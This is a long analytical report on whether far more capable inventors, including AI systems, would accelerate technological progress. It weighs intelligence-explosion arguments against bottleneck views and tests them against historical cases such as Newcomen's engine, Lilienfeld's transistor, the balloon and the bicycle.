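# Would a far more capable inventor speed up technology? How to test it against the history of innovation

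## Defining the question so that evidence can answer it

Technological progress is the appearance and spread of new and better ways of doing things. Economists and historians of technology have long disagreed about what sets its pace, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have since joined the dispute. One side holds that the pace depends mainly on the ability of inventors, so progress would be much faster if inventors were far more capable. The other side argues that even a very capable inventor may have to wait for the other things invention needs, such as earlier knowledge, instruments, materials, experiments that can't be sped up, institutions that pay for the work, and people willing to use the result.

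In this report, a far more capable inventor is a person, group or machine whose thinking goes well beyond that of the best human inventors. The speed-up factor is the rate of technological progress with such an inventor divided by the rate without one, and the dispute is about how large that factor would be. People usually ask the looser question of whether intelligence limits progress. Evidence can hardly settle that question, because it covers claims of very different strength and "intelligence" can mean several different abilities.

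### From "necessary" to "the main limit"

The weakest claim is that invention requires intelligence. Nobody denies it, but it implies almost nothing about whether more intelligence would speed up invention. Laboratories also require electricity, yet doubling the supply to a laboratory that already has enough would not produce more discoveries.

The claim that more intelligence would raise the rate of progress is stronger. Economists express such claims as an elasticity, the percentage rise in the rate of progress when one input rises by one per cent. Any elasticity above zero makes the claim true, even one so small that the effect hardly matters. At an elasticity of 0.05, for example, doubling the input raises the rate by about 3.5 per cent.

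Saying that intelligence is the main limit on progress is a much stronger claim. It requires an elasticity near one, meaning that one per cent more intelligence brings nearly one per cent more progress. It also requires that no other bottleneck would soon limit progress as intelligence increased. A bottleneck is an input that limits output however much the other inputs increase.

People arguing about this subject often confuse these claims. An invention can need both a clever inventor and, say, better steel, and more of either may help. Some people note, correctly, that every invention came from somebody's mind, but then conclude that better inventors would produce proportionately more inventions. Critics make the opposite mistake when they show that an invention also needed better steel and infer that cleverness mattered little.

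### How the inputs of research combine

A research production function is a formula that links a field's rate of discovery to the inputs of research: how much thought people put in, the equipment and experiments available to them, and what they and others already know. Existing knowledge is an unusual input because any number of workers and firms can use the same idea at once. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a published debate about AI and economic growth, contrasts ideas with a building, where each extra occupant leaves less room for the rest. One inventor's success therefore adds to the knowledge all the others can use, and extra thought today can keep raising the rate of discovery later.

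In a hypothetical laboratory, the staff can design ten experiments a month, the equipment can run twelve, and every experiment yields the same amount of progress. If the staff do ten per cent more thinking, they design eleven experiments, the equipment runs them all, and progress rises by ten per cent, so the elasticity is one. If they do twice as much thinking, they design twenty, but the equipment runs only twelve, so the speed-up factor is 1.2, and it would still be 1.2 with a hundred times as much thinking. Someone who measured only the small increase would correctly find an elasticity of one, but would greatly overestimate the effect of a large increase by extrapolating from it.

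In real research, more thought seldom stops helping so abruptly. Staff with twenty designs and room for only twelve can pick the best twelve, so further thought is still useful. In most cases, the elasticity would probably decline gradually as thought becomes plentiful and other inputs become scarce. If it instead stayed at one half over the whole range, a hundredfold increase in thought would bring a tenfold increase in progress.

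Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the same point in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* with the example of an air force, which gains little from hiring pilots once it has run out of planes. He proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" for each task and listing the factors that become limiting when intelligence is abundant. He adds that a limit that is rigid in the short run may give way in the long run, because able people can work on the limit itself. The laboratory staff, for example, could use their surplus ability to redesign the equipment. The same laboratory may then show an elasticity near zero over one year and a much higher one over twenty, so an elasticity figure means little unless the period is stated.

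### Better, faster, more numerous

An inventor can be more capable by thinking faster, by combining many minds or by thinking better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction for machines in his book *Superintelligence*, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarizes it. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is strongest on tasks that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do work that other animals cannot.

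The guide's example is searching the internet for a single fact. Someone who worked at ten times the normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching at normal speed would find it only a little sooner than one, depending on how much their times vary and whether they find a clever way to share the work. If the task were to find a hundred unrelated facts, the ten people could divide the list and do about as well as the one fast searcher. If the answer were in a technical paper that none of them could understand, neither speed nor numbers would help much, and one better reader would beat them all. So an experiment showing that ten searchers barely beat one would not measure the value of speed or understanding.

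Measured returns on adding researchers might still serve as a floor for returns on making a researcher faster. *Superintelligence 5* observes that one comparably fast mind can generally do at least as well as a group at anything the group can do by thinking, since it need not split the task or spend effort on communication. But the inference is shaky, because groups bring a variety of knowledge and approaches and can run experiments in parallel. Ten researchers with ten laboratories can run ten experiments at once, while one very fast researcher with one laboratory would spend most of the time waiting for results.

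The three also differ in how well we can test them against history. The number of researchers has varied enormously and is easy to count. Quality varies between people but has no natural unit. Nobody knows what it would mean for a mind to be ten times as good, so studies must use proxies such as test scores or prizes. Speed has hardly varied on the relevant scale, since no human has ever thought a hundred times faster than another across the board. Evidence about speed therefore has to come indirectly, from how much of a research project consists of thinking.

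Predictions about AI often combine all three. Amodei describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed and running in millions of copies. If such a system sped up a field of research, we could not tell from the result alone which advantage was responsible. Bostrom thinks any of the three forms could eventually be used to build the others, which would make the distinction matter less in the very long run, but it matters a great deal for the rate of progress over a few decades.

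### Invention, development and diffusion

"Progress" needs dividing as well, into invention, development and diffusion. Invention is the first demonstration that something can work. Development turns the invention into a product that works reliably at a price somebody will pay. Diffusion is the spread of the product among the people who could use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on his work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan applies this scheme to AI. Invention yields methods and capabilities, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The next stage, which he calls innovation, yields products, such as a code editor with a language model inside it. Diffusion begins with early adopters who write simple applications for themselves, and continues as people adapt to what the product makes possible.

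An inventor's ability may matter much more at one stage than at another. Suppose a technology takes five years to invent, ten to develop and twenty to spread. An inventor who completed the first stage overnight would bring the technology into wide use in thirty years instead of thirty-five.

Long adoption lags (the time between an invention and its use in a given place) delay the benefit of a more capable inventor, but they don't necessarily make the speed-up factor small. If inventions began to arrive ten times as often, and each still took thirty years to develop and spread, then after thirty years technologies would also come into wide use ten times as often, provided that firms and households could absorb them at that rate. The benefit would be permanently smaller only if the capacity to develop or adopt new technologies were itself a bottleneck.

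### Ability as the chief driver

The classic statement of the view that ability drives everything else is I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, considered a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. He called the outcome an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". His argument depends on the premise that designing a better machine is intellectual work, with nothing else in the process slow enough to matter.

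In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2013) turned Good's argument into a question about returns on investment. If a mind works on improving itself, how much further improvement does each gain make possible? He compares this with a nuclear pile. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, grows steadily and manageably if the average is slightly above one, and grows explosively if it is well above one. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently advanced AI to be in the last case, because it could improve its own algorithms without waiting for a new chip factory.

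Yudkowsky distinguishes the thesis of an intelligence explosion from that of a general speed-up of technology. For technology, the important step comes after the explosion, when the improved mind has to turn its thinking into results in the physical world. The writer Kevin Kelly aims his charge of "thinkism" at this step. Yudkowsky grants that some fields, such as high-energy physics, seem to be short of observations more than of thought. But he expects a rational agent to put its resources into whatever is holding it back, and to learn far more from existing data than people do. He pictures a whole civilisation thinking at high speed in a box with a slow internet connection, and looking for the quickest way to get better hands.

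### Ability as one input among many

The philosopher Magnus Vinding compares this view with its rival using two deliberately simple models. In the first, individual human cognitive ability is by far the main driver of technological and economic progress and by far the main bottleneck. Once machines surpass people in enough cognitive skills, the bottleneck disappears, and the economy might double in months or weeks. In the second, cognitive ability is one important bottleneck among many, and machines that surpass it bring roughly continuous progress along existing trends. Vinding finds the second more plausible but presents the two as ends of a spectrum. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, expects AI to bring explosive growth, but through a whole economy of machines and industries developing together.

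Two meanings of "intelligence" underlie the models. The word can mean what an individual mind can do or the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Sending a spacecraft to the Moon shows a great deal of the second, which resides in a civilisation with its mines, factories, instruments and habits of cooperation rather than in any individual mind. On this view, tools have long been improving themselves, in the sense that people use each generation of tools to build the next, and the process is gradual because it involves so many different tools. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding considers a sudden millionfold increase in the number of agents writing software and argues that hardware production and energy would soon limit their progress. The task would then be to advance the entire economy, which nearly everyone is already working on.

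### What each position predicts

The two positions lead to different expectations about the historical record.

| Test | If ability is the chief driver | If ability is one input among many |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining a far more capable inventor in an earlier era | Later technology arrives much sooner | Missing materials, tools and measurements cause long delays |
| Counting independent inventions (the same thing invented by people who did not learn it from each other) | Rare; inventions wait for exceptional people | Common once the prerequisites exist |
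| Comparing individual inventors | Large differences that persist under equal conditions | Differences shrink when knowledge, equipment and colleagues are equal |
| Comparing research effort with innovation over the long run | Progress rises nearly in step with total research ability | Progress falls behind when other inputs do not keep up |
| Comparing equally able populations | Similar rates of progress | Very different rates, depending on knowledge and institutions |
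| Timing the steps of research | Thinking takes up most of the time | Waiting, building and testing take up most of it |
| Measuring adoption lags | Lags shrink as inventions get better | Lags depend mostly on the adopters |

Few of these tests clearly separate the positions. If several people often invent the same thing at about the same time, prerequisites evidently matter, but a much abler person might have needed fewer of them and succeeded decades earlier. Poor returns on extra researchers would not count against Yudkowsky's view, because he already believes that human science gains very little from added numbers. He attributes this to the way humans communicate and organise themselves, and a single large machine need not have the same limits. Similarly, evidence that the ablest people invent far more than their colleagues does not refute Vinding's second model, which gives cognitive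 ability a significant role. The positions differ on how large the elasticity is and how quickly it falls as ability grows.

Most historical tests cannot assess one version of the chief-driver view, which holds that progress will accelerate only when machines overtake people in the right set of skills, perhaps strategic planning or programming. On this view, surpassing people in arithmetic or memory could never have been enough. No record of purely human invention could contradict this claim, but evidence from fields where AI systems already carry out research could, at least for the skills those systems have.

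## Placing a far more capable inventor in an earlier era

One way to test whether ability drives progress is to imagine a far more capable inventor in an earlier period and ask how much sooner some later technology would have arrived. This becomes a rough but usable test once it includes the details that would decide the answer, such as what the inventor knows and who pays for the metal they need. People on both sides of the dispute leave most of these details out, usually answering in a single sentence. One person says that a genius in ancient Rome would have built a steam engine, and another says that the genius would have left only drawings nobody could use.

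### The procedure

1. Fix the date and place. Rome in AD 50 and Birmingham in 1710 offered an inventor very different workshops.
2. Say what the visitor brings. A visitor with ability alone knows only what a well-read person of the time could know. A time traveller also brings later knowledge, which is a different advantage.
3. Fix the visitor's money, helpers and social standing.
4. Choose a target invention, and define it by what it must do and at what cost. "An engine that uses steam" is too vague, while "an engine that drains a mine more cheaply than horses can" will do.
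5. List the target's prerequisites: the materials, tools, measurements and pieces of knowledge without which nobody can make it work. Then list what each of those requires, and continue down the chain until every item is something the period already had. Note separately whether anyone would have paid for the result.
6. For each missing item, ask whether thought could have supplied it, and how long the building and testing would still have taken.

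The thought experiment places one person who thinks much better and much faster than anyone else alive in an earlier era. We estimate when an invention would then have appeared, and the gain from ability is the difference between that date and the real one. Sending a thousand such people would be a different experiment, because they could also staff the workshops.

The last two steps are the hardest, and either answer needs evidence. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology at The Roots of Progress, proposes standards for both in *Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"*. To show that an invention had to wait for a particular part, he looks for a strong motive, several earlier attempts, a measurable shortfall in those attempts, and a new part that removed it. His model case is the electronic computer. Vacuum tubes let the ENIAC of 1945 multiply over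 2,000 times faster than the Harvard Mark I, which ran on magnetic relays. Crawford concludes that nobody could have built a practical computer before the vacuum tube amplifier appeared in 1907. He is less sure why it then took another 38 years. Engineers may have needed more reliable tubes, or they may have lacked only a key insight, in which case an abler inventor could have saved decades.

Crawford says that anyone who claims an invention could have come much earlier should check every part, material and manufacturing process, since any one of them might have been the obstacle. Few who make the claim have done this.

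### A steam engine in the Roman world

The Romans were not close to an industrial revolution, though the aeolipile has persuaded many people that they were. The device, which Hero of Alexandria described in the first century, is a hollow ball that spins as steam escapes from bent nozzles. In The Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford cites an estimate that James Watt's eighteenth-century engine produced a quarter of a million times as much torque, or turning force. The ball also wasted fuel and had to stop whenever it ran out of water. Crawford adds that the capable engineers working on steam power around 1700 would hardly have bothered with large, complicated piston engines if a spinning ball could have done the job.

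The engine that did drain mines worked on a different principle. Thomas Newcomen, a dealer in iron goods from Dartmouth, had one running near Birmingham in 1712 after ten years of work. Steam at little more than atmospheric pressure filled a cylinder beneath a piston. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down. The piston pulled on one end of a pivoted beam, and the other end lifted the pump rod. The historian Ferguson writes in *The Origins of the Steam Engine* that the first cylinder was 21 inches across with a stroke of more than six feet, and that the engine developed about six horsepower at 14 strokes a minute.

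In the next case, the visitor arrives in Rome in AD 50, bringing only their ability. They have a rich patron and aim to drain a mine more cheaply than people or animals could.

The science would probably not have been the obstacle, although Ferguson calls the seventeenth-century discoveries about air pressure, by Torricelli, Pascal and others, an indispensable prerequisite. In 1615, decades before Torricelli's experiments, the engineer Salomon de Caus described a fountain with copper vessels that drew up water as they cooled after a day in the sun. His design was sound even though he wrongly explained it by nature's horror of a vacuum. A very able Roman could have boiled water in a closed vessel, cooled it and noticed the suction. Newcomen may even have discovered the cold-water jet by accident, when water leaked into a cylinder and the piston slammed down hard enough to wreck the apparatus.

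Metalworking is a harder problem. The historian Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, argues that even with Newcomen's designs, the Romans couldn't have built his engine without developing new technologies, unless they cast every part in bronze. By 1712, European rulers had spent three centuries paying for better cannon, which are pressure cylinders plugged at one end. The exception for bronze may matter more than Devereaux allows, because Newcomen's engine ran at low pressure. Its boiler was a copper vessel much like a brewer's kettle, and its safety valve opened at about 1.5 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. Thomas Savery's rival engine, patented in 1698, had to hold steam at several atmospheres, and it failed in mines because nobody could make vessels strong enough. A visitor to Roman times with a generous patron might have got a crude bronze version of Newcomen's engine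 to work.

Newcomen built his steam engine without accurate cylinder boring, which people often list among the things Rome lacked. Watt's engine did need it. In 1765 Watt realised that the engine would burn much less fuel if the steam condensed in a separate vessel and the main cylinder stayed hot, but he did not have a successful full-sized engine until 1775. Before 1712, according to the Science Museum Group's *Working model of Smeaton's boring mill, 1770*, metalworkers rarely bored holes more than a few inches wide. The engineer John Smeaton later built a mill for large cylinders, but its cutting head had almost no support, so it sagged and cut mainly along the bottom. Around 1775, as Grace's Guide describes, the ironmaster John Wilkinson ran a stout bar through the cylinder and held it in bearings while the cutting head slid along it. Watt could then promise a 72-inch cylinder out of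 true by no more than the thickness of a thin sixpence. The Science Museum Group's *Cast iron boring bar and boring head* attributes the success of his engine to this accuracy.

So Watt, one of the ablest engineers of his century, had the right idea for ten years before he had a good engine. Part of the delay was financial, since he didn't find his lasting business partner, Matthew Boulton, until 1775. Wilkinson's boring machine was a better arrangement of familiar parts, so an even abler Watt might have designed it himself in 1766.

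A more capable inventor could not have given the Romans a use for the steam engine by thought alone. Devereaux points out that Newcomen's engine consumed so much fuel that it was economical only where fuel was almost free, in practice at the top of a coal mine. With few woods left, the British had been heating their homes with coal since the sixteenth century, and by the late 1600s their mines were deep enough to flood. Romans burned mostly wood and charcoal. Their deep mines produced precious metals, so someone would have had to cart fuel to them. The Romans also lacked the later market for steam engines, which British factories used to turn spinning machines. Romans spun thread on hand-held spindles.

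Crawford thinks this account gives too much weight to one lucky combination. In The Roots of Progress' *Why no Roman Industrial Revolution?*, he finds it implausible that the world would still be pre-industrial a thousand years later if Britain had had no coal. But his list of what Rome lacked is longer than Devereaux's, and includes cast iron, basic mechanical linkages, the experimental method, convenient arithmetic and a cheap way to copy a text.

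What the visitor could achieve depends partly on who is right. If Devereaux is right, Rome lacked one peculiar market that even a very clever inventor could not have created. If Crawford is right, Rome was behind in a dozen areas, but an able person could have made progress in several of them, such as arithmetic and linkages, which depend far more on thought than on rare materials. Crawford guesses that a surviving Roman Empire might have industrialised within a few centuries, and a far more capable inventor could plausibly have shortened that time. It seems possible that the visitor could build a working bronze engine within their lifetime, but not that it would be profitable.

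### Lilienfeld's transistor

The transistor is a clearer case, because both the idea and the demand existed two decades before the device. In the 1920s, radios and long-distance telephone lines used vacuum tubes to amplify weak signals, but the tubes were fragile and used a lot of power. In 1925 and 1926, the physicist Julius Lilienfeld applied for patents on a solid replacement, in which a voltage on one terminal would control the current between two others. The Computer History Museum's *1926* identifies his copper sulfide design as what engineers now call a field-effect transistor. Transistors of this general type dominate electronics today.

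Nobody has found a record that Lilienfeld built one. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, a survey of historic inventions, concludes that a working version was almost certainly impossible with the materials of the day. IEEE-USA InSight, an engineers' magazine, adds that high-quality semiconductors were decades away and that the quantum theory of solids, which explains how such a device works, had not yet been developed.

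Researchers at Bell Telephone Laboratories later found that having the right idea was not enough to build a working device. William Shockley thought of a semiconductor amplifier in 1939, and Walter Brattain and others tested devices of this kind without getting any amplification. Shockley tried again in 1945, after calculating that the device should work, and failed again. In 1946 John Bardeen worked out that electrons trapped at the surface of the material could be shielding its interior from the controlling voltage. Bardeen and Brattain got amplification in 1947 from a different design, with metal points pressed against a piece of germanium. A practical version of Lilienfeld's type of device took more than 15 further years of work on materials.

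For a far more capable inventor in 1926, the theory looks like the easiest part of this work. Erwin Schrödinger published the central equation of quantum mechanics that year, and physicists derived a theory of solids from it within a few years, largely on paper. Bardeen's explanation was also a calculation, but it accounted for experiments that had already failed. Without those failures, an inventor would have had many possible obstacles to consider and little reason to pick the one Bardeen identified. Pure germanium and silicon required furnaces, chemistry and repeated measurement, and much of that work came from wartime research funded for radar.

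A more capable inventor would therefore have saved some of the 21 years between 1926 and 1947, though we can't tell from the history how many. Shockley, Bardeen and Brattain, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, had a well-equipped laboratory. If even they spent years getting nothing from a correct idea, saving much of that time would require an inventor who could predict how a dirty surface behaves without first measuring one.

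### The hot-air balloon

The balloon is evidence for the opposite conclusion. In June 1783 the Montgolfier brothers, from a family of French papermakers, sent up a cloth bag lined with paper over a fire of straw and wool. Two men flew across Paris in a larger balloon that November.

A rough calculation shows how little a hot-air balloon required. Air at 100 °C weighs about a quarter less than air at 15 °C, so each cubic metre of hot air can lift about 0.28 kilograms. Lifting 500 kilograms, including the bag, takes about 1,800 cubic metres, which would fill a sphere 15 metres across made from about 700 square metres of cloth. Roman riggers hung larger awnings over amphitheatres. If the bag needs a paper lining, a cautious earliest date for Europe is the fourteenth century, when Italian mills were making paper in quantity. But plain cloth may be enough. In 1975 the explorer Jim Woodman and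 his colleagues built and briefly flew a balloon with a cotton bag and a reed basket, to imitate what ancient Peruvians could have made.

An inventor could also have worked out the principle of the balloon by reasoning. Archimedes had explained floating bodies in the third century BC, and Hero's temple devices used the expansion of heated air. Someone who combined these ideas would have had the theory of the balloon 1,700 years before the Montgolfiers built one. The Montgolfiers themselves lacked the theory and believed that their fire gave off a special light gas.

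Of the three cases, the hot-air balloon best supports the view that ability is the main driver of progress. But the balloon was of limited use because it drifts with the wind and carries very little. Two centuries after the Montgolfiers, people flew hot-air balloons mostly for pleasure. A visitor who gave Rome the balloon would have advanced human flight by more than a thousand years but would hardly have affected the rest of technology.

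### Inventions that came late

The economist Alex Tabarrok calls such cases "ideas behind their time". In Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2010), he contrasts them with ideas ahead of their time, such as Leonardo da Vinci's helicopter, and with ideas so ripe that several people had them at once. His example is experimental economics, which Adam Smith could have started in the eighteenth century but which took off only in the 1960s. The blog Isegoria calls them "time-traveler technologies", because a time traveller could introduce them without first building dozens of other technologies.

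Inventions that could have come much earlier seem to be uncommon. In Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), Tabarrok reports that the writer Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to assess whether each of a wide range of inventions could have come earlier. Most could not have come much earlier. Powered flight, for instance, needed an engine that was powerful for its weight. Such engines appeared around 1880, which makes the late 1880s the earliest feasible date, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The inventions furthest behind their time included the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete. These dates are an AI model's reading of written histories, which tend to cover the parts inventors used and contain little about substitutes that might have worked. Potter has published the prompt and the answers, so readers can check the reasoning behind each date.

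If most inventions appear soon after they become possible, a cleverer inventor can save little time on any single invention whose prerequisites are fixed. For the aeroplane, the most anyone could have gained is about 15 years. But these small savings add up when each invention depends on the one before. Suppose that ten inventions form such a chain, and that each appears 15 years after it becomes possible. The chain takes 150 years. An inventor who needed only three years for each would finish in 30, a speed-up factor of five. Whether 15 years can shrink to three depends on how much of the time went on having the idea and how much on building and testing, so the history of each invention matters.

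The bicycle is the most discussed case. Inventors had wanted a human-powered vehicle since at least the early 1400s, when the Venetian engineer Giovanni Fontana described a carriage that its driver would propel by pulling a rope. For four centuries they kept designing carriages, which were too big and heavy to be practical. In 1817 Karl von Drais, a German baron who had already failed with four-wheeled designs, built a two-wheeled machine that the rider pushed along with his feet. According to IEEE Spectrum, he rode it nearly 16 kilometres in little more than an hour, faster than a typical horse-drawn carriage. Bicycles had pedals by the 1860s. The familiar chain-driven design succeeded commercially in 1885, and air-filled tyres were introduced in 1888.

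Crawford (2019) favours broad economic and cultural explanations for the bicycle's late invention. Few people had the spare time and money to tinker, and few thought of trying. He also stresses that the right design was not obvious. He doubts that bad roads caused the delay, because roads improved after bicycles became common, partly because cyclists demanded it. He doesn't blame competition from horses either, since they cost more to buy and keep. A bicycle that would sell probably needed better metal and rubber, but he thinks early experiments did not, since a builder could make the frame of wood and leave out the gears.

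Crawford's argument about early experiments has since weakened. He had described Drais's machine as wood with iron tyres, both ancient technologies. The computer scientist Nick Szabo then pointed out that it reportedly had brass ball bearings, a much newer part that may have been essential to reduce friction. In a later list of late inventions on The Roots of Progress, Crawford notes that commenters want manufacturing to be given more weight. The bicycle that people bought probably appeared within a decade or two of the materials it needed. The first two-wheeler may have come centuries later than it could have, or the delay may have been much shorter if the bearings were essential.

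John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 needed fewer parts. A shuttle carries thread across a loom, and weavers had always passed it by hand. Kay added wooden boxes to catch it and a string to jerk it across. Crawford quotes the historian Anton Howes, who finds that the invention required no new skill, science or material. He also finds no special incentive for it, since angry weavers eventually drove Kay to France. Howes may undervalue the limited supply of thread. According to Devereaux's account of textile work, spinning took at least 80 per cent of the labour of turning fibre into cloth, so faster looms would soon have run short. That would have reduced the shuttle's benefit, but it hardly explains a delay of several thousand years.

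Two of the longest delays were in medicine. Chemists had known how to make ether since the sixteenth century, and surgeons' patients had every reason to want it, but it took a public demonstration in Boston in 1846 to convince surgeons to use it. The chemist Humphry Davy had suggested in print in 1800 that nitrous oxide might relieve pain during operations. The stethoscope was also simple to make, and the French physician René Laennec began in 1816 with a rolled-up sheet of paper. But listening to a chest is useful only to someone who knows what the sounds mean, and Laennec learned that by comparing what he heard in patients with what he found when he examined their bodies after death. A Roman doctor could have made the tube, but would have needed years of dissections to learn what the sounds meant.

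### Which explanations leave room for a cleverer inventor

Crawford suggests treating invention as a chance event whose odds depend on how badly people want a solution and how many are in a position to find one. In a simple version, *n* people are working on a problem and each has a probability *p* of solving it in any given year. If both numbers stay constant and *p* is small, the average wait is about 1/(*np*) years. A hundred people who each have a one-in-a-thousand chance per year would take about ten years on average, while one far more capable inventor with an even chance each year would take about two. The usual explanations for late inventions fit into this formula, but they differ in how much greater ability would help.

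If a necessary part is missing, *p* is zero for everyone, and greater ability helps only if the inventor can also make the part. Watt might have made the boring mill himself, but Lilienfeld could not easily have made pure semiconductors. The threshing machine seems to be another example, since Crawford attributes its delay mainly to limits in manufacturing.

Lack of demand keeps *n* low, because nobody pays people to work on the problem. A cleverer inventor might find another use for the device or make it cheaper, but can't create the demand that came from a country's many flooded coal mines.

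Howes explains the flying shuttle by arguing that most people never think of improving anything, because innovation is a habit people pick up from other innovators. That also makes *n* low, and it makes ability look less important. Millions of people wove cloth before Kay, and many of them must have been highly intelligent. If Howes is right, they lacked an inclination that an average person could have had. This is easy to miss in the thought experiment, because a visitor who arrives to invent things already has the habit. Any success would then seem due to the visitor's ability, when an ordinary person with the same mission might have done as well.

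Greater ability would have helped most if inventions came late because people were looking in the wrong place. Designers of human-powered vehicles copied the horse and carriage for four centuries, and a more capable inventor might have seen much sooner that a two-wheeled vehicle for one rider would be far lighter. Similarly, the substances used for anaesthesia and the need for it were both well known, but almost nobody connected them. In such cases, more people of ordinary ability would probably have helped too.

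Even with everything in place, some delay is normal. The Roots of Progress puts the delay at a decade or more from an enabling technology to a product on sale, and two or three decades from a scientific discovery. A faster thinker would shorten only part of that, because news has to spread, experiments have to run, and somebody has to raise the money.

### Hindsight and borrowed knowledge

The most common mistake in these thought experiments is letting the inventor know what to aim for. Asking whether a genius could have built a steam engine in Rome assumes the genius already knows that steam is worth years of effort. A real inventor in AD 50 would have seen Hero's steam-driven ball among dozens of other curiosities, including magnets, burning mirrors and amber that attracts straw when rubbed, most of which led to no further inventions for centuries.

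Ferguson uses Newcomen's steam engine to show how strong this illusion is. A standard historian of the steam engine called Newcomen's design "little more than a combination of known parts", which is true but misleading, because he left out many parts that were better known than the ones he chose. These included the crank and flywheel, which later engines used to turn wheels. Smeaton, an exceptionally capable engineer, considered them decades later and rejected them as impractical, though modern readers wonder how Newcomen missed them. Nobody claimed to have built Newcomen's engine before him, and the first radical improvement came about 50 years later.

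Hindsight can also exaggerate the obstacles, because historians know which steps inventors took and may assume that all of them were necessary. Ferguson lists several other working engines that Newcomen could have built, for example with a horizontal cylinder or with steam at a moderate pressure. A far more capable inventor placed in that era might have found an approach that nobody has written about because nobody tried it.

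A fairer test would choose its problems without hindsight. One could list the problems that well-informed people of the period thought promising, including hopeless ones such as perpetual motion and turning lead into gold. One could then ask how a far more capable inventor would have divided their time among them. The estimated gains would probably be smaller because some effort would be wasted, though a more capable inventor should also abandon hopeless projects sooner.

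Two famous stories imagine this experiment with opposite outcomes, but neither separates ability from knowledge of later technology. In Mark Twain's *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court* (1889), Hank Morgan, a foreman in an arms factory, wakes up in sixth-century England. He escapes execution because he happens to remember the date of an eclipse, becomes the king's chief minister, and introduces telephones and railways within a few years. The Church finally turns the population against him. In Poul Anderson's *The Man Who Came Early* (1956), a lightning strike sends an American soldier with some engineering training back to Iceland around the year 1000. He knows about engines and modern ships, but he lacks the tools to make the tools he needs, and he is clumsy at the forge. He kills a man in a quarrel, has no family to protect him, and dies an outlaw.

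Neither man is much cleverer than his hosts, so we can learn little from the stories about the value of intelligence. They differ mainly in what each author gives the visitor at the third step. Twain gives Morgan a royal treasury, along with wire, machinists and good steel more or less on request. Morgan also has years of practice in making machines, and much of what he knows about making them is tacit knowledge (know-how that nobody has written down). Anderson's soldier has textbook knowledge and a place on a farm.

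L. Sprague de Camp's novel *Lest Darkness Fall* falls between them. Its hero is an archaeologist stranded in Rome under the Ostrogoths. Isegoria picks out Arabic numerals and double-entry bookkeeping, both purely information, from the things he introduces there. His attempts at gunpowder and clocks fail. This split between successes and failures is believable, but it shows the value of a traveller's memory, since a visitor with ability alone would have had to invent the bookkeeping.

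### The cases by what was missing

The last column gives a judgement about a visitor with ability alone. The judgements are least certain where nobody has checked every part.

| What was missing | Case | Would a far more capable inventor have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, cheap fuel and some metalworking | Newcomen's engine in Rome | A working model perhaps, a profitable engine no |
| An accurate tool, and money | Watt's engine, 1765–1775 | Yes, by several years, if Watt had designed the boring mill himself |
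| Pure materials, theory and measurements of surfaces | Lilienfeld's transistor, 1926 | Somewhat; the theory would have come sooner, the materials more slowly |
| A light, powerful engine | The aeroplane before about 1880 | Only by improving engines first |
| Reliable tubes, or only an insight | The electronic computer after 1907 | Possibly by decades |
| Good bearings, tyres and chains, and at first the right design | The bicycle | Yes for an early two-wheeler if bearings allowed, little for the version that sold |
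| Knowledge of what chest sounds mean | The stethoscope | Yes, after years of comparing patients with autopsies |
| The habit of improvement | The flying shuttle | Yes, but an ordinary person with the habit would have done as well |
| Somebody to connect known facts | General anaesthesia | Yes, possibly by centuries |
| Somebody to connect known facts | The hot-air balloon | Yes, by centuries, with little effect on other technology |

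## Counting how often several people invent the same thing

Independent inventions, or multiples, are cases where two or more people produced the same thing without learning it from each other. They are closer to a real experiment than thought experiments about earlier eras, which depend on guesses about what somebody might have done. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray reached the same office. Without Bell, the world would probably have had a telephone at about the same time.

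When several people independently reach an invention at once, the usual inference is that it didn't need any particular one of them, and that something they shared, such as a recent discovery or a new demand, made it possible. A high rate of such cases would then count against the view that ability sets the pace of technology. To judge this, we need to know how often they happen and whether we can learn anything from them about an inventor far more capable than any human.

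### The argument from lists

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, an article listing 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Four astronomers found sunspots in 1611, Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn thought that some inventions were probably inevitable.

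Ogburn accepted that inventors have high inborn ability. But a large population always has such people, in roughly the same proportion, so their presence can't explain why one century produces far more inventions than another. The psychologist Floyd Allport, in *Social Change* (1924), sets out the longer version of this reasoning. Human skeletons have hardly changed since before the last ice age, while technology has changed enormously, so better brains can't be the cause. Ogburn thought the cause was the growing stock of earlier inventions that people could combine. Once they had both boats and steam engines, for example, someone was very likely to build a steamboat. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, he had earlier seen promise in eugenics but changed his mind under the influence of anthropologists such as Franz Boas.

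The argument assumes that ability stayed constant and explains past invention by other changes. This is reasonable, but it can't show what would happen if ability rose. Ogburn agreed that a population with greater inborn ability would invent more.

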